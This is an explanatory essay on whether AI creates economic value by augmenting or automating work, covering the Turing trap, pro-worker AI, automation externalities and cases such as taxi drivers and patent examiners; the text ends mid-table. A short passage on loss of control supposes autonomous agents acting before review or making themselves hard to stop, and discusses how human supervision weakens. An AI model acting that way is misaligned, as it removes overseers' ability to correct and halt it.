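# Augmentation versus automation as paths for AI's economic value

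## What augmentation and automation mean, and why the choice matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) can create economic value in two broad ways. Automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do. With augmentation, the person still does the work, but a machine helps them do it better or take on new tasks. Most AI products do some of both, and economists disagree about which creates more wealth and who ends up with it. The choice also matters in debates on AI safety, because much of the automation developers have in mind needs systems that act for long stretches without a human decision.

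A claims handler at a motor insurer receives a report of a collision. Working alone, she reads the report, checks what the policy covers, looks at the photographs, asks a garage for an estimate, decides who was at fault, sets the payment and writes to the customer. Economists call each of these units of work a task, and they model her job as a bundle of tasks.

With AI assistance, she still handles the claim herself. The system summarizes the police report, points to a clause in the policy that may exclude the damage, and drafts the letter. She corrects the draft and decides the sum. Assistance means that a person does the task while the system suggests, drafts or answers along the way.

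Under delegation, she hands over the whole claim and receives the result. This requires an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools in pursuit of a goal. The agent queries the policy database, emails the garage, compares the estimate with those for similar repairs, and returns a proposed payment with the letter attached. Autonomy is how much a system does between one human decision and the next, and the agent has far more of it than the drafting tool, which stops after producing a page. The agent may finish one claim, or five hundred overnight, before anyone looks at its work.

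How much automation this example involves depends on how broadly or narrowly one defines a task, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call "a notional concept" in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. In the assisted version, the machine automates the summarizing of police reports and so augments the handler in the larger task of settling claims. The same applies to whole occupations. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) cites a count of 27 tasks in a radiologist's job. Reading mammograms is one of them, so a machine that does it better than a radiologist has still not automated the whole job. Brynjolfsson also reports that he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates today's agents and is a poor guide to what machines can do now, but jobs still consist of many different tasks.

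### Demand for labor, division of work, supervision

People who call an AI product "augmenting" may mean that it eliminates no jobs, that a person still does the work, or that a person stays in charge. One of these can be true of a product even if the others are not.

Automation and augmentation, strictly speaking, concern the demand for labor. Brynjolfsson argues that when AI lets people do what they could not do before, it complements them and employers still need them. When AI replicates what people already do, it substitutes for them. Augmentation does not guarantee employment, however, because employment also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a month and employs 20 handlers who settle 50 each. Assistance that doubles their pace leaves work for only ten unless more claims come in, and cheaper claims processing does not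 cause more car accidents. Jet engines greatly increased the number of passenger miles a pilot could fly in an hour, but by Brynjolfsson's account the demand for air travel grew so much that airlines ended up with more pilots than before.

Assistance and delegation describe how a person and a system divide the work. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist who want more research on collaboration, describe delegation as telling an agent what to do, walking away and coming back later to verify the work. In collaboration, by contrast, the person takes part throughout and steers the agent as it works. The system's speed alone can move a user from one to the other. They point out that if a colleague leaves the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, the person asking is no longer in a conversation with him and is at best delegating to him.

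Forms of supervision differ in when a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect, so the insurer pays only after the handler clicks "approve." Under monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it, as when the handler follows the agent's payments on a screen and can halt them. Under after-the-fact review, a person checks the completed work, perhaps by sampling settled claims at the end of the week. Companies use "human in the loop" more loosely. Unger and Narayanan consider many arrangements with that label to be delegation, because the human is involved only at the start and the end.

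An AI agent can replace most of a team even when a person must approve each of its decisions. Suppose an insurer with 20 claims handlers and 1,000 claims a month delegates every claim to an agent, but requires a person to read and approve each file before any payment goes out. If each approval takes ten minutes, the reviews need about 167 hours a month, which is roughly one full-time job, and the other 19 handlers are out of work. The remaining handler might also miss the agent's mistakes, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

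In the second case, which involves no agent, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a headset with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors that guides an uncertified technician through the inspection and repair of an airliner. A person carries out every physical step, so the headset would look like an AI assistant. But the United States had 161,000 certified aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and airlines paid that much because the expertise was scarce. Once anyone who can follow directions can do the job, pay falls, even if the airlines hire more technicians. They compare the headset with a second imaginary tool, which recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic and makes the mechanic better at difficult diagnoses. A person still does the physical work with either tool, but the headset takes over the diagnosis, which was the part of the work that commanded the wage.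 The example is hypothetical, so it cannot show how common such tools are, but it does show that workers don't necessarily gain just because a person still does the work.

### From the imitation game to the employment test

The two aims are about as old as computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this as a test of thought and did not discuss its effect on wages. Brynjolfsson complains that matching human intelligence has since become the goal, explicit or not, of thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs.

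Ten years later Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. His evidence came from tracking his own working hours in 1957, when he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot them. He admitted that a sample of one, with himself as the subject, proved little. He also noted that a system with a person in it is not necessarily a partnership. In some large military and industrial systems of the 1950s, which he called semi-automatic, the operators did mainly what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

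Licklider, one of the founders of augmentation, expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably surpass the human brain at most of its functions eventually, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be able to do much military problem-solving on their own by around 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Those who defend augmentation today usually want it to last longer, and they need to explain why people would still add something once machines are good enough to work alone.

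Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) turned the idea into a research program. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, even if it had seemed insoluble. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer that Engelbart called the "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, and the computer redraws it. When he places the windows, the computer calculates that one of them will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart counted the machine as only one of four means of augmentation, along with language, methods of work and training. He wanted to improve the whole system, made up of the trained person and all four means.

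Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, gave the most direct statement of the opposite goal in 2005. In a passage that Brynjolfsson quotes, he wrote that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs at which people earn a living. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, notes a qualification that later discussion tends to omit. Nilsson asked only whether machines could automate the jobs, not whether employers would use them to do so, so a machine could pass the test without replacing any workers. The idea has since moved from a test of research progress to a corporate objective. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence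 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which includes both autonomy and the replacement of human performance.

### What agents can do in late 2026

No agent passes Nilsson's test yet, but agents can do far more than the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered a message and waited for the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without help in its research teams rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar notes in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of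 two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long human testers need for the tasks that the models can do. It published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title warns that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. On METR's original chart, task length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but judgment lags, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues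 that such charts overstate what agents can do, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

### Two questions

People disagree about whether assistive AI can deliver most of the economic gains expected from AI. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will be more effective at collaboration than at automation in many more cases than the reverse. They want firms to build pro-worker technology, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Brynjolfsson also expects augmentation to create more value in the end, and he warns of a "Turing trap" in which people replaced by machines lack the bargaining power to claim a share. Unger and Narayanan attribute the opposing view to most of Silicon Valley, where growth and profit are expected to come from systems that can autonomously do everything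 a person can do. The disagreement is partly about how much of the projected value requires systems that run without supervision, and how the time and wages spent on human checks compare with the errors they prevent.

If assistive AI can deliver most of the economic gains, it may be possible to separate AI's growth benefits from its catastrophic risks. The risk here is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. A person can discard an assistant's bad suggestion, but an autonomous agent's bad action may take effect before anyone has seen it. The more an agent can do between human decisions, the more opportunity it has to cause harm or make itself difficult to stop.

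Proposals for tool AI, which developers would build or restrict to serve human decisions rather than pursue goals on its own, would sacrifice little if both answers were yes. But the two questions depend on different features of a system. Wages depend on whether AI substitutes for scarce human skills, while loss of control depends on how autonomous the AI is and whether supervision works. The mechanic's headset would cut pay while adding almost no autonomy. An agent that searched the insurer's archive for fraud, which no handler ever had time to do, would eliminate no jobs but could still run unsupervised for days with access to the company's systems.

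## The economic case for AI that complements workers

Brynjolfsson makes two separate arguments for augmentation, one about workers' power and one about total value. The argument about power, the Turing trap, would hold even if automation created as much wealth as augmentation.

### The Turing trap

The trap begins in the labor market. A firm that cannot produce without its workers has to pay them enough to stay, and it has to listen to them. Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an indispensable asset can bargain for a share of the proceeds. For most workers, that asset is what they know. An insurer can get a claims handler's judgment only from her, so it has to keep dealing with her. Once it owns a system that holds the same knowledge, it can copy the system and do without her, so her bargaining power falls even if she keeps the job.

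Brynjolfsson acknowledges that a society could automate everything and still share the income through taxes and transfers, but he doubts that this would last. People who contribute nothing the machines' owners need would depend on those owners' decisions, and could do little if the owners changed the terms. He also expects concentrated wealth to bring concentrated political power, so workers would lose influence over the transfers they had come to depend on. The trap would then sustain itself, because workers would need political power to win back a share of the income but would have lost the economic bargaining power it came from.

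Brynjolfsson's main evidence for the political step of his argument is an analogy with free trade. Economists proposed that countries open their markets and compensate the workers who lost out, but by his account the winners gained power and reneged on the compensation. This is a good reason to distrust promises of later redistribution, but it is weaker evidence that the losers are stuck, because, as he notes, the backlash led to import tariffs. Workers who had lost their bargaining power in the factory could still vote. Pensioners also live largely on transfers without supplying labor, and they still have political influence in most democracies. For workers to be trapped, the owners of AI would need enough influence to outweigh elections, which Brynjolfsson treats as a risk, not a certainty.

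### Whether augmentation creates more value

Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation creates more value than automation because people with machines can do things that nobody did before, so the value isn't limited to that of existing tasks. To illustrate the limit, he imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his day, including herding sheep, weaving tunics, making clay pots and repairing carts. The Greeks would have gained a life of leisure, but their health and living standards would have come nowhere near ours, because even free and unlimited pots are worth only so much.

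History gives some support to Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that AI can create more value by complementing workers than by replacing them. "The Turing Trap" argues that most of the value economies have created since ancient times came from goods and services that no ancient king could buy. About 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which Brynjolfsson attributes to better tools, since an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Amazon gained far more by reinventing the bookstore than it would have by putting robot cashiers into existing shops.

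These examples are good evidence that new goods are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones, but much weaker evidence that people must go on doing the work. Daedalus's machines leave the Greeks poor because the list of tasks in the thought experiment is fixed, and machines that could also invent would add to it. Brynjolfsson's diagram shows a small area of automatable tasks inside a much larger area of things that people can do with machines, but it has no region for new tasks that machines could do alone. Yet he admires a chess program from the AI company DeepMind that plays in a style no human had and needs no human partner. The wage and occupation figures come from a period when machines could seldom do new kinds of work unaided, and he warns that past patterns may not continue.

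### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues explain that expertise commands a high wage only if valuable work requires it and few people have it. They compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but a guard earns about $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and apprenticeship. Acemoglu and colleagues then sort technologies into five categories, which all raise productivity but differ in their effects on the value of expertise and on the labor share, the part of national income or of an industry's value added that goes to workers.

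| Technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Device that reads blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
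| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics | Up | Up | Yes |

An electric cable stripper lets an electrician finish sooner but does not guarantee higher pay. If each electrician installs twice as much cable and the price of installation falls by 60 percent, revenue per electrician drops by a fifth. A better model of the same stripper works the same way, so Acemoglu and colleagues see little difference between augmenting labor and augmenting capital. Neither moves tasks between people and machines, and labor's share of income barely changes.

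A robot that installs cable takes that task from electricians. They lose the work however much cable customers buy, and their knowledge of how to install it loses its market value. The oxygen reader lets a medical technician do what used to take a phlebotomist, a laboratory technician and a doctor or nurse. The medical technician gains, but the others may lose unless they move on to harder work. Ethernet and fiber optics created new cabling work, which people did. They raised demand for new expertise without making other workers' expertise obsolete. In everyday use, "augmentation" covers the cable stripper, the oxygen reader and the new cabling, but workers can count on gaining only from the new cabling.

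Acemoglu and colleagues also use new tasks to explain why two centuries of automation have not driven the labor share to zero. The US labor share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century, and labor receives a larger share in rich, heavily automated countries than in poor ones. In US manufacturing, however, the labor share fell from 74 to 46 percent of value added between 1981 and 2016. New tasks do not necessarily help the people displaced by machines. After 1980, automation mostly affected production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more formal education.

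Acemoglu and colleagues' three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show how hard the pro-worker standard is to meet. The headset for untrained technicians counts as automation. The diagnostic assistant belongs in two categories, because it creates new work by letting trained mechanics handle rare faults they couldn't fix before, but it also brings novices up to expert level sooner, which exposes experienced mechanics to more competition. The third tool, AMT Liftoff, teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first through simulated repairs and then with live guidance on the job. Almost nobody does that work yet, so the trainees don't displace existing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call only Liftoff unequivocally pro-worker, and they concede that such tools may be rare.

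Their real examples are harder to classify. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, built an assistant that reportedly halved the time engineers need for maintenance reports, but there are no data on how it affected wages. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that handles phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments, which closed the gap in customer ratings between them and other couriers. Acemoglu and colleagues count the chatbot as pro-worker, but hearing couriers already made those calls, so by the economists' own definitions it looks more like expertise-leveling. They also admit that an employer could turn an assistant for cleaners into a surveillance tool with hardly any technical change. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, Johnson defines pro-worker AI by how firms deploy it.

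The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. It requires AI to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and its price tends to fall as more people acquire it. Gans points out that education has the same effect. Universal schooling ended the advantage of the few who could read and write, but nobody concluded that schools were bad for workers.

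Demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it, which in principle resolves the contradiction. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Gans's objection is stronger for expertise-leveling, where incumbents lose for the same reason that newcomers and customers gain. Calling the effect on wages "ambiguous" may be accurate, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to encourage a tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work. In practice Acemoglu and colleagues seem to side with the newcomers, because they want looser licensing rules that would let nurses do that work.

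### How reliable a replacement has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues are confident in collaboration largely because they think a replacement must deliver "near-flawless performance almost all the time". Nobody would keep a spreadsheet that made up values, or an investing agent that wasted money when unsupervised. A collaborator can be useful even if it is far from perfect, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor diagnose better although it never settles the diagnosis.

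How reliable a replacement has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose an insurer saves $30 on every claim it delegates to an AI agent, and a wrong settlement costs $500 to correct. The insurer comes out ahead as long as the agent's error rate is less than six percentage points higher than the claims handler's. If a wrong settlement costs $50,000, the margin shrinks to 0.06 percentage points. Mistakes are expensive in surgery and investment, but not in much office work. Machine translation still makes mistakes, yet Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly as the technology has spread.

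The stethoscope is also a poor model for an AI collaborator because an AI, unlike a stethoscope, can propose a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. Bad advice is harmless only if the user recognizes it, which takes time and skill. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of people and AI perform worse than people or AI would alone.

Their claim weakens further as agents improve. Fewer errors make delegation worthwhile for more tasks, beginning with those where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Greater reliability can also make people worse supervisors, because someone who finds one error in a thousand files has little reason to read the next thousand carefully. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon which found that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as it grows more reliable.

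Acemoglu and colleagues limit the claim to the present and think machines able to exceed all human capabilities are a distant prospect. If they are wrong about the timing, AI's errors will not protect expert work for long. Collaboration would then make economic sense only where people added something a reliable machine lacked.

### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that much AI investment goes to automation rather than to tools that complement workers, though their evidence is anecdotal. If the complementary tools are so productive, profit-seeking firms should already be buying them. Acemoglu and colleagues allow that these tools may be less feasible or less profitable than they think, but they find market failure a more convincing explanation.

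Some of the failures come from employers' incentives to automate. Workers with specialized knowledge often earn more than they could elsewhere, an excess economists call a rent. Managers can capture that rent for shareholders by making those workers replaceable, and where relations with a union are hostile, they may also automate to weaken it. The US tax code adds to the incentive by placing a heavier burden on firms that hire labor than on firms that invest in equipment or software. Brynjolfsson adds that the top federal tax rate in 2021 was 37 percent on labor income and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

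Either incentive can waste resources. Suppose a firm pays $125 for a worker to do a job that a machine could do for $110. If the worker receives $100 of that $125 and the government takes $25 in tax, the firm saves $15 by automating, but the economy loses $10 because it spends $110 on a machine to free labor worth $100. The result is the same if there is no tax and the worker receives the whole $125 but could earn only $100 elsewhere.

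According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the technology industry may be biased toward "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. When a machine halves the cost of a product, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which creates work for other people. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker can displace just as many people but leaves customers almost nothing extra to spend. Taxes and rents that make inferior machines profitable would encourage so-so automation.

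Acemoglu and colleagues attribute developers' focus on automation to path dependence and ideology. The leading AI companies have built their expertise and business models around selling automation software to other companies. Start-ups follow because they build on the same platforms and often hope to sell their technology to the leading AI companies. Pro-worker tools may need years of investment, while automation products are ready to sell. The ideology is the field's long-standing ambition to build machines that outperform people at everything, which influences what researchers work on and what funders support.

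### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a market failure that would arise even if automation were highly productive and nobody cared about inequality. Laid-off workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce spending. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the rest falls on other firms in the market.

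In one model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. A task costs w with a worker and c with AI, so automating it saves s = w − c. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, and laid-off workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, but the firm that automates it loses only ℓ/N in sales. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Each firm maximizes its own profit by automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated a smaller share, (s − ℓ)/k.

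With their illustrative values, automating a task that costs $100 in wages and $30 with AI saves a firm $70 but reduces the industry's sales by $35. If there are seven firms, each bears only $5 of that loss. Each automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35 percent. A firm that held back alone would forgo the savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at 35 percent, so competition makes the problem worse.

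Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies, and only a tax on each automated task ($30 in this example) removes the excess automation. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce it. A universal basic income or a tax on profits leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, and voluntary agreements fail because every firm gains by breaking them.

These results depend on how much of the spending lost to layoffs is replaced. The basic model has one industry and fixed wages, and owners spend none of their profits in that industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall or owners spend more, the excess automation shrinks but persists under plausible conditions. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, however, firms would automate too little.

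*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies monetary policy, which is not among the six policies, in a model with a similar problem. Automation shifts income from workers, who spend most of it, to capital owners, who save more. This may cause a slump if policymakers do nothing, but it leads to a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment. Investment drives the boom at first, and later workers also consume more, because higher production outweighs their smaller share of it. The central bank may have to accept higher inflation early on, and later it may be unable to cut interest rates far enough. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest adding employment subsidies or cuts in labor taxes. In their model, the harm from lost demand depends heavily on economic policy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that this harm is already occurring.

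The model also doesn't favor AI assistance in itself. If an AI assistant doubled the pace of an insurer's claims handlers and the insurer dismissed half of them, the loss of those workers' spending would do the same damage as if AI had replaced them directly.

### Gans's question and the nine policies

Gans asks what the market fails to price. For fossil fuels the answer was pollution, but he finds no equally clear answer in the case for pro-worker AI. The free-market think tank AEI repeats his question in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) and also argues that government planners lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies.

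The tax code is a good answer to Gans because it makes labor artificially expensive compared with machines, and economists can measure the gap. Rents are also an answer, because a firm that automates to capture them ignores what its workers lose, though nobody yet knows how much AI investment is made for this reason. The demand externality is an unpriced harm in the strict sense, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not rely on it. Brynjolfsson adds that a company that trains its workers loses part of the benefit when they leave for a competitor, so companies train too little, and new technology often requires a lot of training.

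Path dependence and ideology, at least as Acemoglu and colleagues present them, are not enough to rebut his argument. If pro-worker tools were more profitable, a developer who ignored them out of habit or conviction would leave the profits to a competitor. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect the market to correct some of this in the long run. Path dependence could be a market failure if the pioneers of pro-worker tools produced knowledge that rivals could use for free, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not identify such a spillover.

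Their nine policy directions fall into three groups:

- **Public spending and expertise:** steer AI in health care and education toward supporting staff, build AI expertise in government, fund research on collaboration, and award public money through competitions.
- **Taxes and competition:** tax labor and capital more equally, and enforce antitrust law against dominant AI companies.
- **Workers' rights and access to occupations:** give workers a say in how firms use AI, protect their expertise from uncompensated use as training data, and loosen occupational licensing.

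Gans calls the list mostly unobjectionable but sees no clear connection between it and a bias in the market. The tax proposal does have that connection. The health care and education proposals are justified on different grounds, since the government has to decide what to buy anyway. Public insurance programs pay for 43 percent of US health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Looser licensing would let more people use AI to do skilled work, but it would also expose incumbents to competition, and Gans remarks that doctors would not consider it pro-worker.

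Brynjolfsson shares some of AEI's doubts about planners. He thinks officials probably can't define in advance which technologies will augment people, and he prefers broad incentives that nudge managers toward augmentation, much as a carbon tax encourages many kinds of cleaner energy.

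## Whether augmentation belongs to the system or to its use

A government that wants to fund pro-worker AI directly has to recognize the right products in advance, which is difficult even for a modest search tool. In 2021 the US Patent and Trademark Office began adding AI to the software its examiners use to look for prior art, the earlier patents and publications that may show an invention isn't new. Previously, an examiner could spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. With a feature called More Like This, she marks a document as relevant and within seconds gets others about the same concept, even if they use different words.

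Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively classify the tool as pro-worker. If examiners spend the hours they save on deeper comparisons and harder judgments, their expertise becomes more valuable. If they only finish the same work sooner, the tool may only save labor. The software is the same either way. Whether it augments examiners could depend on how its developers designed it, how the patent office deploys it, or the wider economy.

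### Building AI to work with people

Unger and Narayanan emphasize design the most. In October 2026, they argued that developers neglect the technical problems of collaboration because they build today's agents for people to delegate work to.

Unger and Narayanan want "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in before the work is finished. Such agents are hard to train outside programming. Public code repositories record how programmers revise their work, but there is no comparable public record of how lawyers draft a brief or doctors reach a diagnosis. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents had learned to produce finished programs in machine code that people can't read. They think those agents would replace programmers, whereas agents that write readable code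 can amplify programmers' work.

Speed matters too. Users now choose between quick but superficial chatbots and thorough but slow agents. Many programmers report that supervising coding agents has taken away their "flow", the absorbed concentration that depends on immediate feedback, and left them overloaded and burned out. Unger and Narayanan hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that better-designed agents could restore flow. They also want people to be able to steer an agent continually while it works, which mainstream coding agents allow only in a primitive form.

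*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by He, Kim and colleagues, provides some evidence that people can effectively supervise the plans of a group of AI agents. It describes a prototype and a user study in which people did so by inspecting and changing the intermediate steps. Whether this was worthwhile depended on how much effort it took, how much control it gave and how much was at risk.

These features make collaboration easier but don't ensure it. An insurer can leave a white-box agent running overnight and never open its log. Such agents also need records of expert work, which are useful for automation too. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that the companies now collecting these records often want to build black-box agents for more occupations.

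AI developers also build what benchmarks reward. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object that most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, which steers research toward replacing people. They propose measuring how much better people achieve their goals with AI. Their suggested pilot would compare four ways of fixing real problems in open-source projects: a software developer alone, an AI alone, and the two together, either in real time or asynchronously. Researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work and whether the developers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Tests without AI before and after the session would show whether the developers had learned anything.

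Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict how a complex model will behave. They also cite Chen and Chan, who found that language models helped non-experts approach expert quality in creative work when the models gave feedback on what people had written, but harmed experts' work when the models did the main writing.

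Tests with people are slow, expensive and noisy, so Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests for basic screening, use simulated users for quick iteration, and save real participants for systems close to deployment. They admit that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue and cognitive biases, which often cause people to miss a machine's mistakes. The results could also encourage automation, because an employer would have a reason to leave the person out if the AI did as well alone as with a person.

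### Taxi drivers and navigation software

*The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, argues that a machine built to replace one group's skill can augment many other people. Its main example is London taxi drivers, who since 1865 have had to pass a test of "the Knowledge", a mastery of the city's streets that takes most of them three to four years to acquire. Fifteen years before the brief appeared, nobody could match them at finding the way. Phone software then automated navigation by offering the best route for free, and taxi drivers' wages fell.

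But far more people can drive than can memorize a city's streets. Uber and Lyft combined navigation software with digital dispatch and opened the work to almost anyone with a car. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb report that the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and that by 2023 more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber alone.

Their model generalizes the example. A product requires two tasks in equal amounts, one of which takes a rare skill. Dividing the tasks between two people wastes a share β of the output, so firms hire only skilled workers, who do both. When a machine takes over the skilled task at a cost of c per unit, anyone can spend the whole day on the other task. If there are α workers in total for every skilled worker, the most the industry can pay its workers goes from 1 to 2α(1 − β)(1 − c).

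With three workers for every skilled one, and with β and c both at 0.2, that maximum is 3.84. This outcome is the "Turing Transformation". If every worker already has the skill, and β and c are both 0.4, the maximum is 0.72, so pay could fall if firms adopted the machine, as in Brynjolfsson's Turing trap. The 3.84 overstates the gain to workers, because the newcomers give up what they earned elsewhere. The model also omits any fall in the product's price as the industry expands. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb leave open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to keep the gains.

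Acemoglu and colleagues don't consider ride-hailing pro-worker, because it turned drivers' expertise into a commodity. They calculate that taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States earned 67 percent of the average income in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018. They count about 780,000 of these drivers in 2018, nearly four times as many as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb do, so the size of the expansion is uncertain. But both groups agree that the newcomers benefited and now vastly outnumber the incumbents. They disagree about whose gains should count, and studying the navigation software more closely wouldn't settle that.

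Deployment only partly explains the taxi example, since the outcome also depended on how many people could already drive. Still, a taxi company could have given the same maps to its licensed drivers and kept everyone else out. Acemoglu and colleagues' assistant for cleaners shows the role of deployment more clearly. They guess that it relies on much the same technology as the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers, and that the two differ in what each employer wants from the technology.

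### Examiners, backlogs and hiring

The patent office faces a similar choice. Squires (2026), the office's director, testified that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025. By May 2026 it had nearly 774,000 unexamined applications and nearly 8,800 examiners, not counting those who handle designs, according to FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*. Suppose the examiners are keeping pace with new applications, and a search tool then makes each of them 10 percent more productive. The office could keep all its examiners and reduce the backlog by about 47,500 applications a year, or hold the backlog steady with about 8,000 examiners.

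So far the USPTO has chosen to hire. In March 2026 it was about to introduce more AI search tools and planned to hire about 900 examiners that fiscal year and 1,100 the next, according to Robertson's *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (2026). The number of examiners had dipped a year earlier, from 8,599 in fiscal year 2024 to 8,516 in March 2025. Sughrue's *USPTO Update Eleven Months into the New Administration* (2025) attributes this partly to a federal hiring freeze and to pressure on examiners to give up remote work, neither of which was related to the software. A government audit in November 2026 warned that the office could not sustain its backlog goals if workforce strain and attrition continued, according to Brachmann's *GAO Report* (2026).

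This record shows that the size of the workforce depended heavily on budgets and personnel policy. A future director with a smaller backlog could use the same tool, More Like This, to cut staff. The record doesn't show whether the tool created any jobs, because nobody knows how many examiners the office would have hired without it.

### Fertilizer, bank tellers and the elasticity of demand

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) considers classifying AI as augmenting or automating too tenuous a basis for policy. He argues that AI's effect on workers is a property of the economy. Fertilizer, for example, reduces the number of workers farms need, even though it looks like augmentation because it increases the harvest without automating any task. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms can grow what people will buy with fewer workers.

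The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a tool doubles output per worker and the price halves. If the elasticity is e, customers buy 2^e times as much. Each worker produces twice as much, so employment is multiplied by 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1).

| Elasticity (e) | Purchases | Employment |
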